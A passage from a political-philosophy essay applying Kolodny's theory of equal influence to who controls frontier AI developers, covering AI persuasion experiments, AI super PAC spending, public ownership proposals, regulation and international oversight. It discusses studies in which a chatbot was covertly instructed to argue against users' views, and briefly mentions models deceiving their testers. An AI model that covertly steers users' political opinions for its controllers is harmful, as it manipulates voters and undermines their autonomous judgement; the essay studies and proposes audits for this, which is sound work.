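People must also keep their opportunity to influence those who decide, though they don't have to use it. Someone who doesn't vote in an election is nobody's inferior, but people cannot permanently give up their right to vote, even willingly.

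People need an equal opportunity for informed influence, so the opportunity is unequal if only the councillors know that the library's roof is about to collapse. The influence must also be autonomous, meaning that people act on judgements they reached by freely reflecting on what they take to be relevant reasons. If a developer who wants the site tricks residents into thinking the building is full of asbestos, the residents partly carry out the developer's will when they vote.

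Finally, equal influence can't be a favour. A landowner who could overrule the vote, but lets it stand because he feels generous, is still above everyone else. This condition partly answers Pettit's complaint that Kolodny lets equal influence rest on the dispositions of powerful people. Cox (2022), in *Democracy and Social Equality*, quotes an earlier article in which Kolodny requires the powerful to hold back because others are "entitled" to that restraint. A landowner with that attitude would not think he was being generous. Pettit could still reply that the town depends on the landowner keeping that attitude.

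People have formal influence through their votes, and informal influence when they persuade their neighbours, organise a campaign or give money to one. Sharp describes Kolodny's view as permissive about voting systems but demanding about informal influence. The view requires limits on inequality of wealth because people can turn wealth into influence. Kolodny doubts that any society can fully meet the requirements for informal influence.

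### Hyman, Loman and the people

Since 10,000 people can't vote on every library fine, they need officials, who will have more power than everyone else. Kolodny's principle of supersession is meant to show how this can leave nobody inferior. The argument has three steps:

1. Hyman has more opportunity than Loman to influence Beta, an office with power over Loman. Hyman might hold the office himself or sit on the committee that runs it. So far, Loman is Hyman's inferior.
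2. Another body, Alpha, controls Beta. Loman is now subordinate to whoever can influence Alpha, and no longer to Hyman as such.
3. Loman has as much opportunity to influence Alpha as anyone else, including Hyman. If Alpha is the people as a whole, it is not a natural individual and can't be Loman's superior. None of its members has more say in it than he does.

In an example from Valliere, Hyman owns Loman as a slave, and an emperor controls what slave owners may do. The second step alone does not help Loman. He may be safer, but he can object to being beneath the emperor as well as Hyman, and to courtiers having influence that he lacks. Only the third step introduces downward equalization, where equality at a higher level of decision tempers inequality at a lower one.

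Suppose Hyman is a director of a Californian AI developer, Beta is its board, and Alpha is the American electorate, which controls the board through the law. If Loman is a voter in Ohio, all three steps could hold. For the rental applicant in Nairobi, the third step fails. American control of the board would put her under an electorate in which she has no vote. That would not make her anyone's equal, though she might well prefer it to being under seven directors.

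### Three kinds of control

Supersession works only if Alpha really controls Beta. Kolodny distinguishes three kinds of control that the residents of a block of flats might have over its manager.

The residents have occupancy control if they can choose and replace the manager, and they have more of it if they can do so every year instead of every ten years.

Directive control is the ability to tell the holder what to do, as when residents tell their manager to mend the lift before painting the stairs. It is stronger if the manager has little discretion over how to carry out instructions and if the residents can issue new ones at short notice.

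Regulative control is the power of review. If the manager bans bicycles from the hall, the residents can lift the ban at next week's meeting.

Kolodny argues that, under certain conditions, voters can use elections to direct officials, even though elections seem to give them only occupancy control. Voters must have a sufficient range of candidates, reliable information about what each would do, and the chance to form their own opinions about it, and they must choose on that basis. Parties must revise their plans to win votes, and people must be able to take part in parties and outside movements. Officials must then consider it their duty to follow the directions they were elected on.

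Kolodny admits that direct democracy tempers officials' power more fully than representation does, and claims only that representation can temper it enough. Valliere's objection to settling for enough therefore applies here too. How much of each kind of control is enough remains vague, though Wilson thinks this vagueness may be inevitable.

### Whether officials remain superiors

Suppose a police officer stops a man at night and orders him to empty his pockets. The officer's chief answers to a mayor, and the man has the same vote for mayor as everyone else. Valliere would say that the officer is still the man's superior during the stop, even though the man has a small influence over the officer's superiors at another time and place. On this view, equal influence mainly protects citizens from one another, by ensuring that none has more say over the police than another.

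Kolodny has since made a similar concession, that impersonal justification and least discretion cannot change the fact that one person is under another's power. He could say the same about equal influence. The dispute would then be about whether anything objectionable remains, which seems to depend on how closely the power is controlled. If the officer may search people only on published grounds, and the man can get a ruling the next morning, little depends on the officer's will. If the only control is an election three years away, Valliere's description is more accurate.

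Valliere also suspects that Hyman would have more influence over Alpha than Loman has. A mayor can call a press conference to defend the police, while the man with the empty pockets can only complain to his friends. This is a problem for the third step of the argument, and better control over the mayor doesn't solve it.

Sharp considers a different objection, that slaves would not be the equals of an elected master, and adds that nobody would be the equal of an elected absolute monarch either. But he thinks this objection oversimplifies Kolodny, who also requires regular elections, a good reason for the office and no excess discretion, conditions that no slave master could meet.

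Sharp more strongly challenges the idea that the people rank above their politicians. Voters choose politicians, but politicians also influence what voters want, so each has power over the other, and people often disagree about who is leading whom. Sharp finds Kolodny's conditions for elections too weak, because a party can revise its platform to please voters without being under their control, and also too strong, because many voters will never form independent opinions about policy. Kolodny can reply that he is describing an ideal democracy. This protects his theory but leaves citizens of actual democracies with some complaint against those who govern them.

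Wilson is concerned about the time between elections, when Kolodny does not require further popular control. He asks whether citizens would then be free only while they vote, as Rousseau said of the English. Kolodny defends his view by arguing that no procedure exists between elections to determine what a fair response to everyone's conflicting wishes would be. An official who followed the loudest letters or the latest poll would not obviously be treating people as equals. Wilson doubts that the fair response is always so indeterminate.

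His concern is especially serious for AI, because a model that nobody had heard of on election day may be in use in every hospital two years later, and no party will have promised anything about it.

### Representatives who argue back

Kolodny's view seems to make representatives messengers. Bistagnino (2025), in *Rescuing Democratic Representation From Equal Influence*, objects that in good representation, voters tell a representative what they want, the representative explains what other people need, and both may change their minds. She thinks directive control leaves too little room for this.

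Kolodny replies that his view is less rigid than the book suggested. Representatives may follow the will they expect voters to express at the next election instead of the one expressed at the last. They may even follow their own judgement if voters actually chose them for that, though he thinks voters seldom do. They may also try to persuade people by rational argument, but not by deception or manipulation. If they demonstrably fail to persuade people, however, going ahead anyway is undemocratic. He points out that an autocrat, too, could hold a lively public debate about every decision and then do as he pleased.

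He also considers Bistagnino's ideal unrealistic in a large country, because millions of people can't discuss things together as a university department can in a meeting. AI might change this, since a model can talk with millions of people separately and summarise their views for a representative. But whoever controlled the model would have a lot of influence over the summary.

### Whether equality requires democracy

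Kolodny has changed his position on whether democracy is strictly necessary. In 2014, in a passage that Cox quotes, he called it "necessary for full or ideal social equality". His 2023 book leaves the question open. Sharp calls the change striking, and Wilson notes that other factors, such as equal consideration, might be sufficient. Kolodny's 2025 reply, with its two thresholds, is firmer again about the higher levels of the state.

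Cox argues that equality does not require democracy. He imagines a society whose voting machines secretly count the votes of half the citizens twice, though no result ever changes. Nobody knows, so nobody defers to the people with double votes, and Cox thinks everyone still relates as equals. On his view, unequal power is bad because people can use it to extract deference or other special consideration.

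This explains well why a known inequality is worse than a secret one. But if an engineer discovered the fault, citizens with single votes would surely want it repaired, even after learning that it had changed nothing. Cox could reply that they would worry only about what might happen once people knew. Still, it would be odd to tell them that they had been equal until they learned of the fault. The question matters for AI because its controllers could gain influence over an election without anyone noticing.

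### How well AI persuades

AI can persuade people on political questions. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin, Hewitt and colleagues, 2025), nearly 77,000 British adults discussed political issues with AI models. Conversations were more persuasive than written messages from the same model, by 41% for GPT-4o and 52% for GPT-4.5. A month later, 36% to 42% of the effect of talking to GPT-4o remained. The methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make their claims less accurate.

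Hause Lin and colleagues reported in *Nature* in 2025 that, among about 2,300 Americans, a model arguing for Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters almost 4 points towards her on a 100-point scale. Effects in Canada and Poland were around 10 points. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) reports that conversations with AI also had sizeable effects on behaviour such as giving money.

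Participants in these experiments had agreed to talk about politics with a model that was trying to persuade them. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested something closer to what a developer might do in secret. They built their own chatbot and recruited 3,160 people, who used it for four weeks before the test began. For the next eight weeks, one group's chatbot covertly argued against each user's view of universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, whenever the subject fitted the conversation. The other participants used an ordinary chatbot, and at the end some of them had one openly persuasive conversation.

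| | Eight weeks of quiet persuasion | One open conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Change in attitude, in standard deviations | 0.034 | 0.36 |
| Change in support for a payment of $1,500 a month | 1 percentage point | 21 percentage points |
| Typical length of the passages on basic income | 54 words | 212 words |

The 1-point change was too small to distinguish from zero. The main difficulty was finding a chance to bring up basic income. The chatbot did so in only about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of its users never encountered the subject, even after the researchers added features to encourage talk about the economy. Users who did encounter it did not change their minds much either. Compared with the other group, the chatbot's users rated it as slightly more biased and were less willing to recommend it, but they trusted it about as much.

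This is reassuring about a developer that hides a political message in ordinary conversations, but less so when people raise the subject themselves. In a side experiment, Velez and colleagues paid participants to discuss social media with the chatbot, which described social media unusually favourably to some of them. The attitudes of that group moved by 0.168 standard deviations, and more than half of the effect remained three weeks later. Someone who asks a model whether Congress should regulate its developer is in a similar position to these participants.

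Such conversations are still rare. In one week of September 2026, about 0.51% of American conversations with Claude concerned elections or voting, and about one in 10,000 asked for a voting recommendation. But the experiment changed only the chatbot's instructions. A developer could also train a model to be more persuasive, or adjust its answers on many subjects at once, though such a broad change would be easier to detect.

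### Argument, manipulation and help

Persuasion does not always make people less autonomous. A neighbour who changes someone's vote by explaining that closing the library would cost more than keeping it open has given them a relevant reason. AI can do this too. According to a review that Velez and colleagues cite, conversations with AI reduced belief in conspiracy theories by an average of 0.45 standard deviations across nine trials. A model could also make informed influence more equal by explaining a 200-page bill to someone who can't afford a lawyer.

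It is hard to tell from the size of a change in opinion whether people reasoned their way to it. *DeliberationBench* (2026) proposes comparing how people's opinions change after talking to a model with how they change in deliberative polls, where ordinary people study and discuss an issue before giving their opinions. This seems a useful check, because if a model moved people in the opposite direction from a well-run discussion, the difference would need explaining. Similar changes would be weaker evidence of autonomy, since a good argument and a misleading one can lead people to the same conclusion.

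If voters rely on a helpful model to understand the laws that govern its developer, the developer can make them worse informed by updating the model. Their informed influence would then depend partly on the developer's goodwill. Persuasive ability also differs between developers. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) compared models from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, and found that Anthropic's tended to be the most persuasive. Those who control Anthropic would therefore have more influence than their rivals if they chose to use their models for political persuasion.

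### What AI money bought in 2026

AI controllers can also use money, the older kind of informal influence. In the United States, a super PAC is a committee that can spend unlimited sums on elections if it doesn't coordinate with candidates. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) describes two networks of super PACs. OpenAI's president and some of its investors funded Leading the Future, which started in August 2025. Its rival, Public First, favours tighter regulation, and its donors include Dario Amodei, who gave $1 million. Anthropic itself gave millions to a related nonprofit on condition that the nonprofit did not spend the money on elections.

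The two networks spent $50.7 million on the 2026 primaries. They spent $21.3 million of this supporting or opposing one congressional candidate, Alex Bores, who had sponsored New York's RAISE Act in the state assembly. *What AI companies want for their midterm millions* (Stan, 2026) explains that the super PACs backed by OpenAI and investors wanted to block state rules on AI and punish lawmakers who pushed for them.

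The money achieved less than its donors probably hoped. As public anger over data centres and jobs grew, the networks became more cautious, and by late October only 5% of their direct spending had gone to contested races in the general election. Stan (2026) reports in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* that most of the Republicans whom AI super PACs backed went on to lose.

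These defeats show that voters can resist a well-funded campaign, but they don't make influence equal. Kolodny's condition concerns people's opportunity for influence, and someone who gives $1 million has a much larger opportunity than someone who gives $50, whether or not their candidate wins. The same is true of donors who want stricter regulation. Spending can also affect policy without winning an election, because a state legislator who has seen $21.3 million spent on one primary may decide not to propose a bill.

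### When the overseers' judgement is the target

Persuasive power threatens equal influence more directly than it threatens most other tempering factors. A flight attendant who charms the passengers, for example, still has no authority over them after landing, and a reason for keeping a model away from criminals is good or bad whatever the public thinks of it. Equal influence, however, consists in people's own judgements affecting what the powerful do. If the powerful can manipulate those judgements, people may keep their equal votes but cast them as the powerful want.

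In Kolodny's terms, Alpha no longer controls Beta if Beta's members determine what Alpha's members want. The Anaconda mining company came close to this in Montana, where it owned most of the major daily newspapers until 1959. Montanans could elect legislators to regulate the mines, but many of them learned about the mines from a newspaper the company owned.

The people who control a model are subject to the law too, and they would have far more influence over it than anyone else, even if the model swayed all voters alike and so arguably left them one another's equals. Suppose 10 million people vote on a law to regulate developers, and half of them use the same model. If a quiet instruction changed the votes of just 1 in 100 users, the people who gave it would have changed 50,000 votes. The effect on each user would be as slight as in the eight-week experiment, and might be smaller still on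 an issue that people already felt strongly about, but the inequality between the controllers and an ordinary voter would still be enormous.

Secret persuasion has to appear in what a model writes, so Velez and colleagues suggest that independent auditors could look for it. Auditors could ask a model the same questions about AI regulation every week and investigate any shift in the developer's favour. This would catch a crude change quickly, but it might miss a model that adapts to what it remembers about each user, because an auditor's new account has no history. To catch that, auditors would also need to see real conversations from users who agreed to share them.

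## Public ownership and democratic control of frontier developers

Auditors who find that a model favours its developer need somebody who can act on the finding. Voters could do so if they had equal influence over a public institution that controlled the developer. This equal influence would provide the higher-level equality that downward equalization requires. How much it tempered the controllers' power would depend on how far the public could choose them, direct them or review their decisions.

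### A share of the profits

In June 2026, Donald Trump and Bernie Sanders, a left-wing senator from Vermont, both suggested that Americans should own part of the AI industry. Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026) quotes Trump's hope that "the American public essentially becomes a partner". Stan's *Trump eyes public stake in $850bn OpenAI as Sanders wants 50%* (2026) points out that Trump had already taken stakes in Intel and IBM but had no legal mechanism for doing the same with AI developers.

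Some developers liked the idea of public ownership. OpenAI's *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026) proposed, among other measures, a public wealth fund that would give every citizen a stake in AI-driven growth. Tech Policy Press objected that the mechanisms were vague. In July, Moon's *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government* (2026) cited a Financial Times report that Sam Altman had suggested giving American sovereign funds 5% of each leading AI company. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Proposes Handing Over Up To 5% Stake To US Government* put OpenAI's own offer at between 1% and 5%, after more than a year of talks with White House officials. PYMNTS's *Anthropic, White House Have Not Discussed Government Stake in Firm* (2026) reported that Anthropic had not discussed a stake with the White House.

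At the $850 billion valuation in Stan's headline, 5% of OpenAI would be worth $42.5 billion, or about $125 for each American. If the fund paid out 5% of its value a year, each person would get about $6 annually. Gifts from several companies would raise this, and a large enough payment could help the freelance translator turn down work that depends on AI. The payment would answer a claim to improvement, but it would not give people a say in decisions about AI. New Global Politics makes the same distinction in an essay on democratizing AI, arguing that wider access and benefits fall short of democracy, which needs a fair and equal way of making decisions together.

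The table compares what the public would gain from different arrangements, assuming that its officials act for it.

| Arrangement | Choosing who runs the developer (occupancy control) | Telling them what to do (directive control) | Overruling them (regulative control) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cash dividend | None, because the money comes without a vote | None, because nobody has to follow a recipient's instructions | None, because recipients can only take the money or refuse it |
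| Non-voting shares | None, because other shareholders elect the directors | None, because the directors answer to those who elect them | None, because the holder has no veto |
| Passive shares, as at Intel | Almost none, because the government has agreed to vote with the board | None | Almost none |
| Golden share, as at US Steel | One director | None | A veto over certain decisions |
| Half the votes, as Sanders proposes | A veto over directors, and perhaps half the board | Some, with support from other directors | A veto over whatever the board or shareholders vote on |
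| Regulation | None | General rules | Strong if the regulator can act quickly |
| Nationalisation | Full | Full | Full |
| A publicly built model | Full over the public model, none over private ones | The same | The same |
| An international inspectorate | None | Limits that states have agreed on | Only if states let it stop a model |

### Shares with votes

The US government bought 9.9% of Intel in August 2025, paying $8.9 billion for 433.3 million shares. It got no board seat and no right to information, and it agreed to vote with the directors except in a few matters. It also got the right to buy another 5% if Intel gave up majority ownership of its chip factories, which discourages Intel from doing so but does not forbid it.

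A much smaller holding can carry more control. As Fortune (2025) reported, the Trump administration demanded a "golden share" in US Steel before it would let the Japanese company Nippon Steel buy the company. The share came with a veto over some company decisions and the right to name a director. That September, US Steel dropped a plan to stop processing steel slabs at a plant in Illinois after officials threatened to use the veto. This regulative control worked within weeks. But the share's terms clearly confuse the office with the person who holds it, because they give the powers to Trump by name while he is president and only afterwards to the Treasury and Commerce departments.

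Even a large voting stake may go mostly unused. The government put nearly $50 billion into General Motors after the 2008 financial crisis in return for about 60% of the company, according to OPB's *Intel agrees to give US government $8.9B stake in its company* (2025). The Obama administration helped to choose a new board, so voters had occupancy control through their officials, but it refused to run the carmaker. It sold the last shares in 2013, at an overall loss of roughly $10 billion.

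A 5% government stake in an AI developer would give the public less control than the same stake in an ordinary company, even if the shares had votes, because minority shareholders in AI developers decide almost nothing. The OpenAI Foundation appoints all of OpenAI's directors, and Mark Zuckerberg can outvote all of Meta's other shareholders combined.

### The Sanders bill

Sen. Bernie Sanders's American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act, introduced on 18 June 2026, is the most detailed of the proposals. Companies with at least $200 million a year in AI revenue would pay a one-time tax of half their shares, which the fund could never sell. Companies that also had other businesses would first have to split off their AI operations. His office estimated in *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund* that a yearly payout of 5% would give everyone in America more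 than $1,000.

Five per cent of $7 trillion is $350 billion, or just over $1,000 each for about 340 million people. The cash payments alone would therefore use up nearly all the money also meant for health care, education and housing. The money would have to come from company dividends, and Sanders acknowledged, according to Roll Call, that many AI companies do not yet make a profit.

Under the bill, a seven-member commission would vote the fund's shares. The president would nominate its members from a bipartisan list from Congress, and the Senate would confirm them. According to the bill's official summary, *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, no more than four members could belong to the same party, and separate members would represent labour, fund management, AI safety, privacy and public safety.

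With half the votes, the fund could block a proposal but would need one more vote to pass it. The companies would hand over shares in proportion to those outstanding, which suggests that the fund would get half of each class. If Meta's AI business kept Meta's present share structure after the split, Zuckerberg's 61% of the votes would fall to about 30%. It is less clear how the fund could take half of a single special share, like the one that lets Anthropic's trust choose directors. Sanders offered a way around this in a speech in the Congressional Record, reproduced on GovInfo, when he promised the public equal representation on each company's board.

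An American would then influence a developer through a long chain. Voters choose the president and senators, who choose the commissioners, who vote on directors, who supervise the chief executive. Valliere asks why adding a second questionable hierarchy should fix the first, when a citizen only helps to elect the people who control a superior. The second hierarchy can help only if each link constrains the next, and two links look weak. Wyoming and California each have two senators, so a Wyoming resident has about 67 times as much influence over the Senate as a California resident. And in 2025 Trump dismissed enough directors of the Tennessee Valley Authority, a federally owned power company, to leave its board unable to act. If a president could dismiss the commissioners in the same way, they would answer mainly to the president.

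The commission's mandate also contains a conflict, because it would have to promote both public safety and the companies' financial solvency, and millions of people would expect a cheque that depends on profits. Kimball (2026), in *Bernie Sanders wants the government to own AI companies*, warns that a government that owns AI companies has an incentive to make sure they never fail. The bill partly addresses this by forbidding bailouts from the fund, but Congress could still protect its investment with generous contracts or weak safety laws. A public body that never received the profits would find it easier to order an expensive delay.

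### Regulation and publicly built models

Roll Call wrote that the bill was unlikely to pass a Republican Congress. Regulation can provide most of the regulative control that a golden share does, without anyone having to buy or seize a company. Its weaknesses are that regulators seldom decide who runs a company and that the public seldom chooses the regulators.

The second weakness is easier to fix. Several American states elect the commissioners who regulate power companies. In November 2025, Georgia voters removed two of theirs after a campaign about rising electricity bills and data centres. Electing an AI commissioner with the power to suspend a model would leave fewer intermediaries between voters and that decision, though developers could spend heavily on the election.

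Referendums would remove even more. Sharp thinks they satisfy equal influence better than representation does. Voters could decide, for instance, how long a company may use an unreleased system before inspectors examine it. Money would be a problem here too. In 2020 Uber, Lyft and other companies spent about $200 million on a successful California ballot measure that let them avoid treating their drivers as employees.

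A government could also build its own model. In September 2025, two Swiss public universities and the national supercomputing centre released Apertus, along with its training data and code. Swiss voters can influence the parliament that funds these institutions, but this gives them no control over OpenAI or Anthropic. A public model helps mainly by making it easier to stop using private ones. Apertus is far from the frontier, so a hospital could use a model like it for routine records but would probably still want a stronger one for difficult diagnoses.

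Valliere describes a "facilitative" society, in which officials with a little extra power only help other people carry out their own projects. A public computing centre comes closer to this than a public chatbot, because whoever trains a chatbot also has to decide how it behaves. A tenants' group could bring the centre its own plan for testing letting software, and the staff would only have to decide whether the plan was safe and when the machines were available.

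### Officials who also hold force

On paper, nationalisation would give the public all three kinds of control. Ackerman (2026), in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, calls AI a weapon of mass destruction and argues that oligarchs should not hold one. But public ownership of America's nuclear weapons has not given citizens much control over their use, because the president alone can order it.

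The main objection to nationalisation is that it would give more power to officials who already control the police, the army and the enforcement of court judgments. A chief executive who wanted to silence a journalist could close her account, but a president who controlled the same company could also have her arrested, using the model to help find grounds. On Kolodny's view, the state's power is already great enough to need every available kind of tempering.

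Nationalisation could also reduce several developers to one. Valliere points out that a smaller body is easier for the public to control, which is a reason to prefer one developer. But the researcher banned by one company would then have no other developer to turn to.

Supporters can reply that private ownership does not keep AI away from officials. The US government forced Anthropic to restrict two models in June without owning any shares in the company. Governments can buy the strongest systems, and in an emergency they may be able to commandeer them. Nationalisation would also bring constitutional limits. In 1995 the US Supreme Court held that Amtrak, the national passenger railway, had to respect free speech because the government had created it and controlled its board. A state-owned developer would presumably have to do the same, so it could not ban customers for their political opinions,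 which a private company can usually do.

This reply is partly right. Courts could protect the journalist's account, but they would find it much harder to notice that a model had become slightly more favourable to the government. Anyone who nationalised a developer would therefore need to keep it separate from the army and police, give its directors fixed terms, and let opposition parties inspect its training. Without these arrangements, a private company under strict regulation seems safer for equality, because different people would then control AI and the police, and they could at least obstruct each other.

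In *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (R Street Institute, 2026), Adam Thierer objects that every major technology eventually brings demands for central management or public ownership. The US government ran the country's telephones for a year from August 1918, and many callers noticed higher charges. This history is a reason to distrust such demands, but AI may not be like the telephone, because a telephone company does not choose what its callers say to each other.

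### Knowledge and speed

Elected governments may also know too little to direct a developer. Most legislators could not judge whether a new training method makes a model more likely to deceive its testers, and developers often pay several times a civil servant's salary to people who can.

Legislators don't need to answer that question themselves. In aviation, elected representatives can decide how much risk to passengers is acceptable and pay engineers to check the aircraft. The same division of work could suit AI, as long as the government employs enough people who understand the models and has the right to examine the models. Experts can still settle a question of values while appearing to settle a technical one. For example, experts who set a test to allow one dangerous answer in a million are judging how much danger people should accept.

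Democratic control is harder when decisions are fast, since a law can take years while a developer may change a model in an afternoon. One arrangement would let the controllers act at once but make their decision lapse unless a public body confirms it. The US War Powers Resolution of 1973 works roughly like this. The president must report to Congress within 48 hours of sending troops into hostilities and must normally withdraw them after 60 days unless Congress agrees. Presidents have often evaded it, partly by disputing what counts as hostilities. A rule for AI would need a clearer trigger, such as any restriction that cuts off access for more than a million people.

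This would suit a decision to withhold a model, which can be reversed, but publishing a model's weights is irreversible and so would need approval beforehand.

### Whether more participation helps

Himmelreich (2022), in *Against “Democratizing AI”*, opposes the demand that more people take a more active part in more decisions about AI, from design to use. He argues that AI does not need this kind of participation to be legitimate, and that such participation duplicates existing institutions and uses resources in ways that lead to injustice. He also argues that it creates moral problems of its own, including things the public overlooks, and that it is the wrong response to the injustices that prompt the demand. He would instead make the executive and administrative parts of government more democratic.

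One objection is that people have unequal resources for taking part. If Nairobi held an evening meeting about each update to a model used for letting homes, retired landlords would attend more often than tenants with two jobs. Such meetings could increase the influence of the better organised side.

But Kolodny's theory requires that people have an equal opportunity to influence decisions, not that they attend meetings. A vote for the people who appoint a capable regulator may provide that opportunity without demanding much of them. Of Himmelreich's objections, Kolodny would reject the first, because if the controllers' power puts other people beneath them, those people have a complaint that good results alone do not answer. In *Don't Give Up on Democratizing AI for the Wrong Reasons*, Zimmermann, Zeppa and colleagues (2025) contend that eight common arguments against democratizing AI seem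 plausible at first but rest on misconceptions.

Himmelreich's objection about duplication raises the question of whether Americans already control developers, since Congress could regulate almost anything a developer does and Americans may have chosen not to interfere. Kolodny allows that people can have an opportunity without using it. For example, residents who could lift a ban on bicycles at next week's meeting still control their building manager if they leave the ban in place.

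The comparison fails mainly because regulative control has to be quick, and Congress may need years to do what the residents can do in a week. Much of the control Americans now have over developers is the power to create better control later. Existing institutions might be enough if Congress gave an agency the power to act within days.

### People abroad without a vote

None of these reforms would give the rental applicant in Nairobi a vote. She might still benefit, because if American inspectors found that a model marked down applicants for gaps in employment, they might make the developer correct it everywhere. Limits on the executives' discretion would also temper their power over her.

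But equal influence among Americans does not temper this power for her. British women won the same voting rights as men in 1928, which made Britain much more democratic. But Kenya was a British colony, and the change brought Kenyans no closer to being the equals of the people who governed them. Arguably they had more superiors, since millions of women had gained some influence over the Colonial Office.

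In a remark that Valliere quotes, Kolodny writes that "what matters is one's equal relative influence, not the absolute extent" of it. By that standard, it is still an inequality if each American voter has a tiny influence and people elsewhere have none. National control would replace subjection to a handful of people with something more like caste, in which every member of one population has a say that every member of another lacks. This caste would be very mild if American officials took everyone's interests equally seriously.

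Public ownership and democratic control often exclude foreigners. The government's order to Anthropic in June restricted foreign nationals, and the Sanders bill has a similar limit, since its fund would pay only Americans. Sanders's office justifies public ownership by saying that AI rests on "the collective knowledge of humanity". That argument seems to support paying everyone, which would reduce the first payout to about $43 per person, and giving the applicant a say as well.

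The political philosopher Robert Goodin argued in 2007 that if everyone a decision might affect should have a vote on it, then nearly everyone in the world should have a vote on nearly everything. Many people think this refutes the principle. Kolodny's claim is narrower because it concerns people who are subject to a continuing power, and being affected by a decision is not enough to make someone subject to a power. His claim would exclude most foreigners from a vote on Ohio's school budget, but it would not exclude the applicant from decisions about a model that keeps evaluating her.

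Her own government can help with some of those decisions. Kenya could require developers to let its regulator test any model that screens tenants, and forbid rental agents to use any that failed. She has an equal vote in Kenya, which would temper this part of the developer's power. A developer might leave a small market rather than comply, but leaving would be much harder if the African Union's 55 members, with about 1.5 billion people, adopted a common rule.

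Kenya can't use this kind of regulation to control what happens inside a Californian data centre. A company's decision to train a more dangerous model, or to keep one for its own use, can affect Kenyans who never encounter the product. Equal standing in these decisions would have to be international.

### What a global framework would add

On 23 November 2026, UN Secretary-General António Guterres called on countries to develop a global framework for managing AI risks within a year. He wanted independent oversight to support it, Al Jazeera reported in *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year* (2026).

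In August 2025 the UN General Assembly created a panel of 40 experts to assess AI's risks and benefits, and a regular dialogue on AI between governments. The panel's reports may inform policy but may not prescribe it, so they can make people's influence better informed but can't give people any control. Independent oversight could add regulative control, but only if the overseers could inspect developers and someone were required to act on their findings.

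An international AI agency could be modeled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose inspectors visit nuclear sites and report to a board of 35 countries. The board can refer a violation to the UN Security Council, but the United States and China, which have most of the world's AI computing power, can each veto action there. An agency with this design would therefore constrain American and Chinese developers far less reliably than those in other countries.

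Even without vetoes, it is hard to say what would count as equality in a global body. If every country has one vote, a citizen of Tuvalu, which has about 10,000 people, has well over 100,000 times as much influence as a citizen of India. If votes are proportional to population, India and China together have more than a third of them, and Kenya has 0.7%. The Council of the European Union combines the two rules by requiring, for most decisions, the support of 55% of member countries representing 65% of the population. That seems a reasonable compromise between equality among countries and equality among people, though only equality among people matters directly on Kolodny's theory.

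A Chinese citizen cannot vote out the officials who would cast his country's vote in a global body, so that body might add another layer of people above him. Drawing its members by lot from the world's population would avoid this. In 2021, organisers used a lottery to choose 100 people from around the world for an assembly on climate change, which advised but could not make decisions. A similar group could at least ask developers questions that diplomats prefer to avoid.

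A framework for managing risks would probably not help the applicant get her flat either, since a rule about gaps in employment doesn't endanger anyone's life. It could help with decisions Kenya cannot control, such as whether a developer may run a dangerous system in secret. If Kenya had a vote on the inspectors' mandate, she would have a very small influence over those decisions through her government. That is much less than Kolodny requires for a power above his second threshold, but she has almost no influence now.

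### Workers and users

International agreement may take many years, and some people under the controllers' power, such as employees, are easier to represent. German companies with more than 2,000 employees must let workers fill half the seats on the supervisory board, which appoints the executives. The chair breaks ties, and shareholders can choose the chair if the two sides disagree. This gives workers some occupancy control. One reason it would suit AI developers is that engineers know what the company is doing, so a director they elected would be harder to mislead than most outsiders.

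It would do less for everyone else. Many engineers own shares in their company and would lose money from a delay, and they are closer than almost anyone else to the people who control it. A wider electorate might help. *Time* magazine reported in 2023 that a contractor had paid workers in Kenya less than $2 an hour to label violent and abusive text for OpenAI. They were not OpenAI's employees, so an ordinary staff election would have excluded them. The Sanders commission would include a member for labour, but the president would choose them. That member would be useful to workers, but workers would have much more control over a representative they could replace.

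In 2009 Facebook promised to treat a user vote on its rules as binding if more than 30% of active users took part. In November 2012 it proposed to abolish these votes, and in December it held a last one on the proposal. About 88% of those who voted wanted to keep the votes, but only around 670,000 people took part, when about 300 million were needed to make the result binding, and Facebook abolished them.

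An AI developer could avoid the impossible threshold by choosing a few hundred users at random, paying them for their time, and letting them delay a change to the model's rules for 60 days. This would be a modest form of regulative control, and it could include users in countries with no influence over American law. But unless the company's charter required it and someone outside the company could enforce it, it would last only as long as the company found it convenient.

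The letting agent in Nairobi would be eligible for such a panel, but the applicant would not, because she has never used the model. A panel on tenant screening should therefore draw from people who have applied for a flat, whether or not they have an account.
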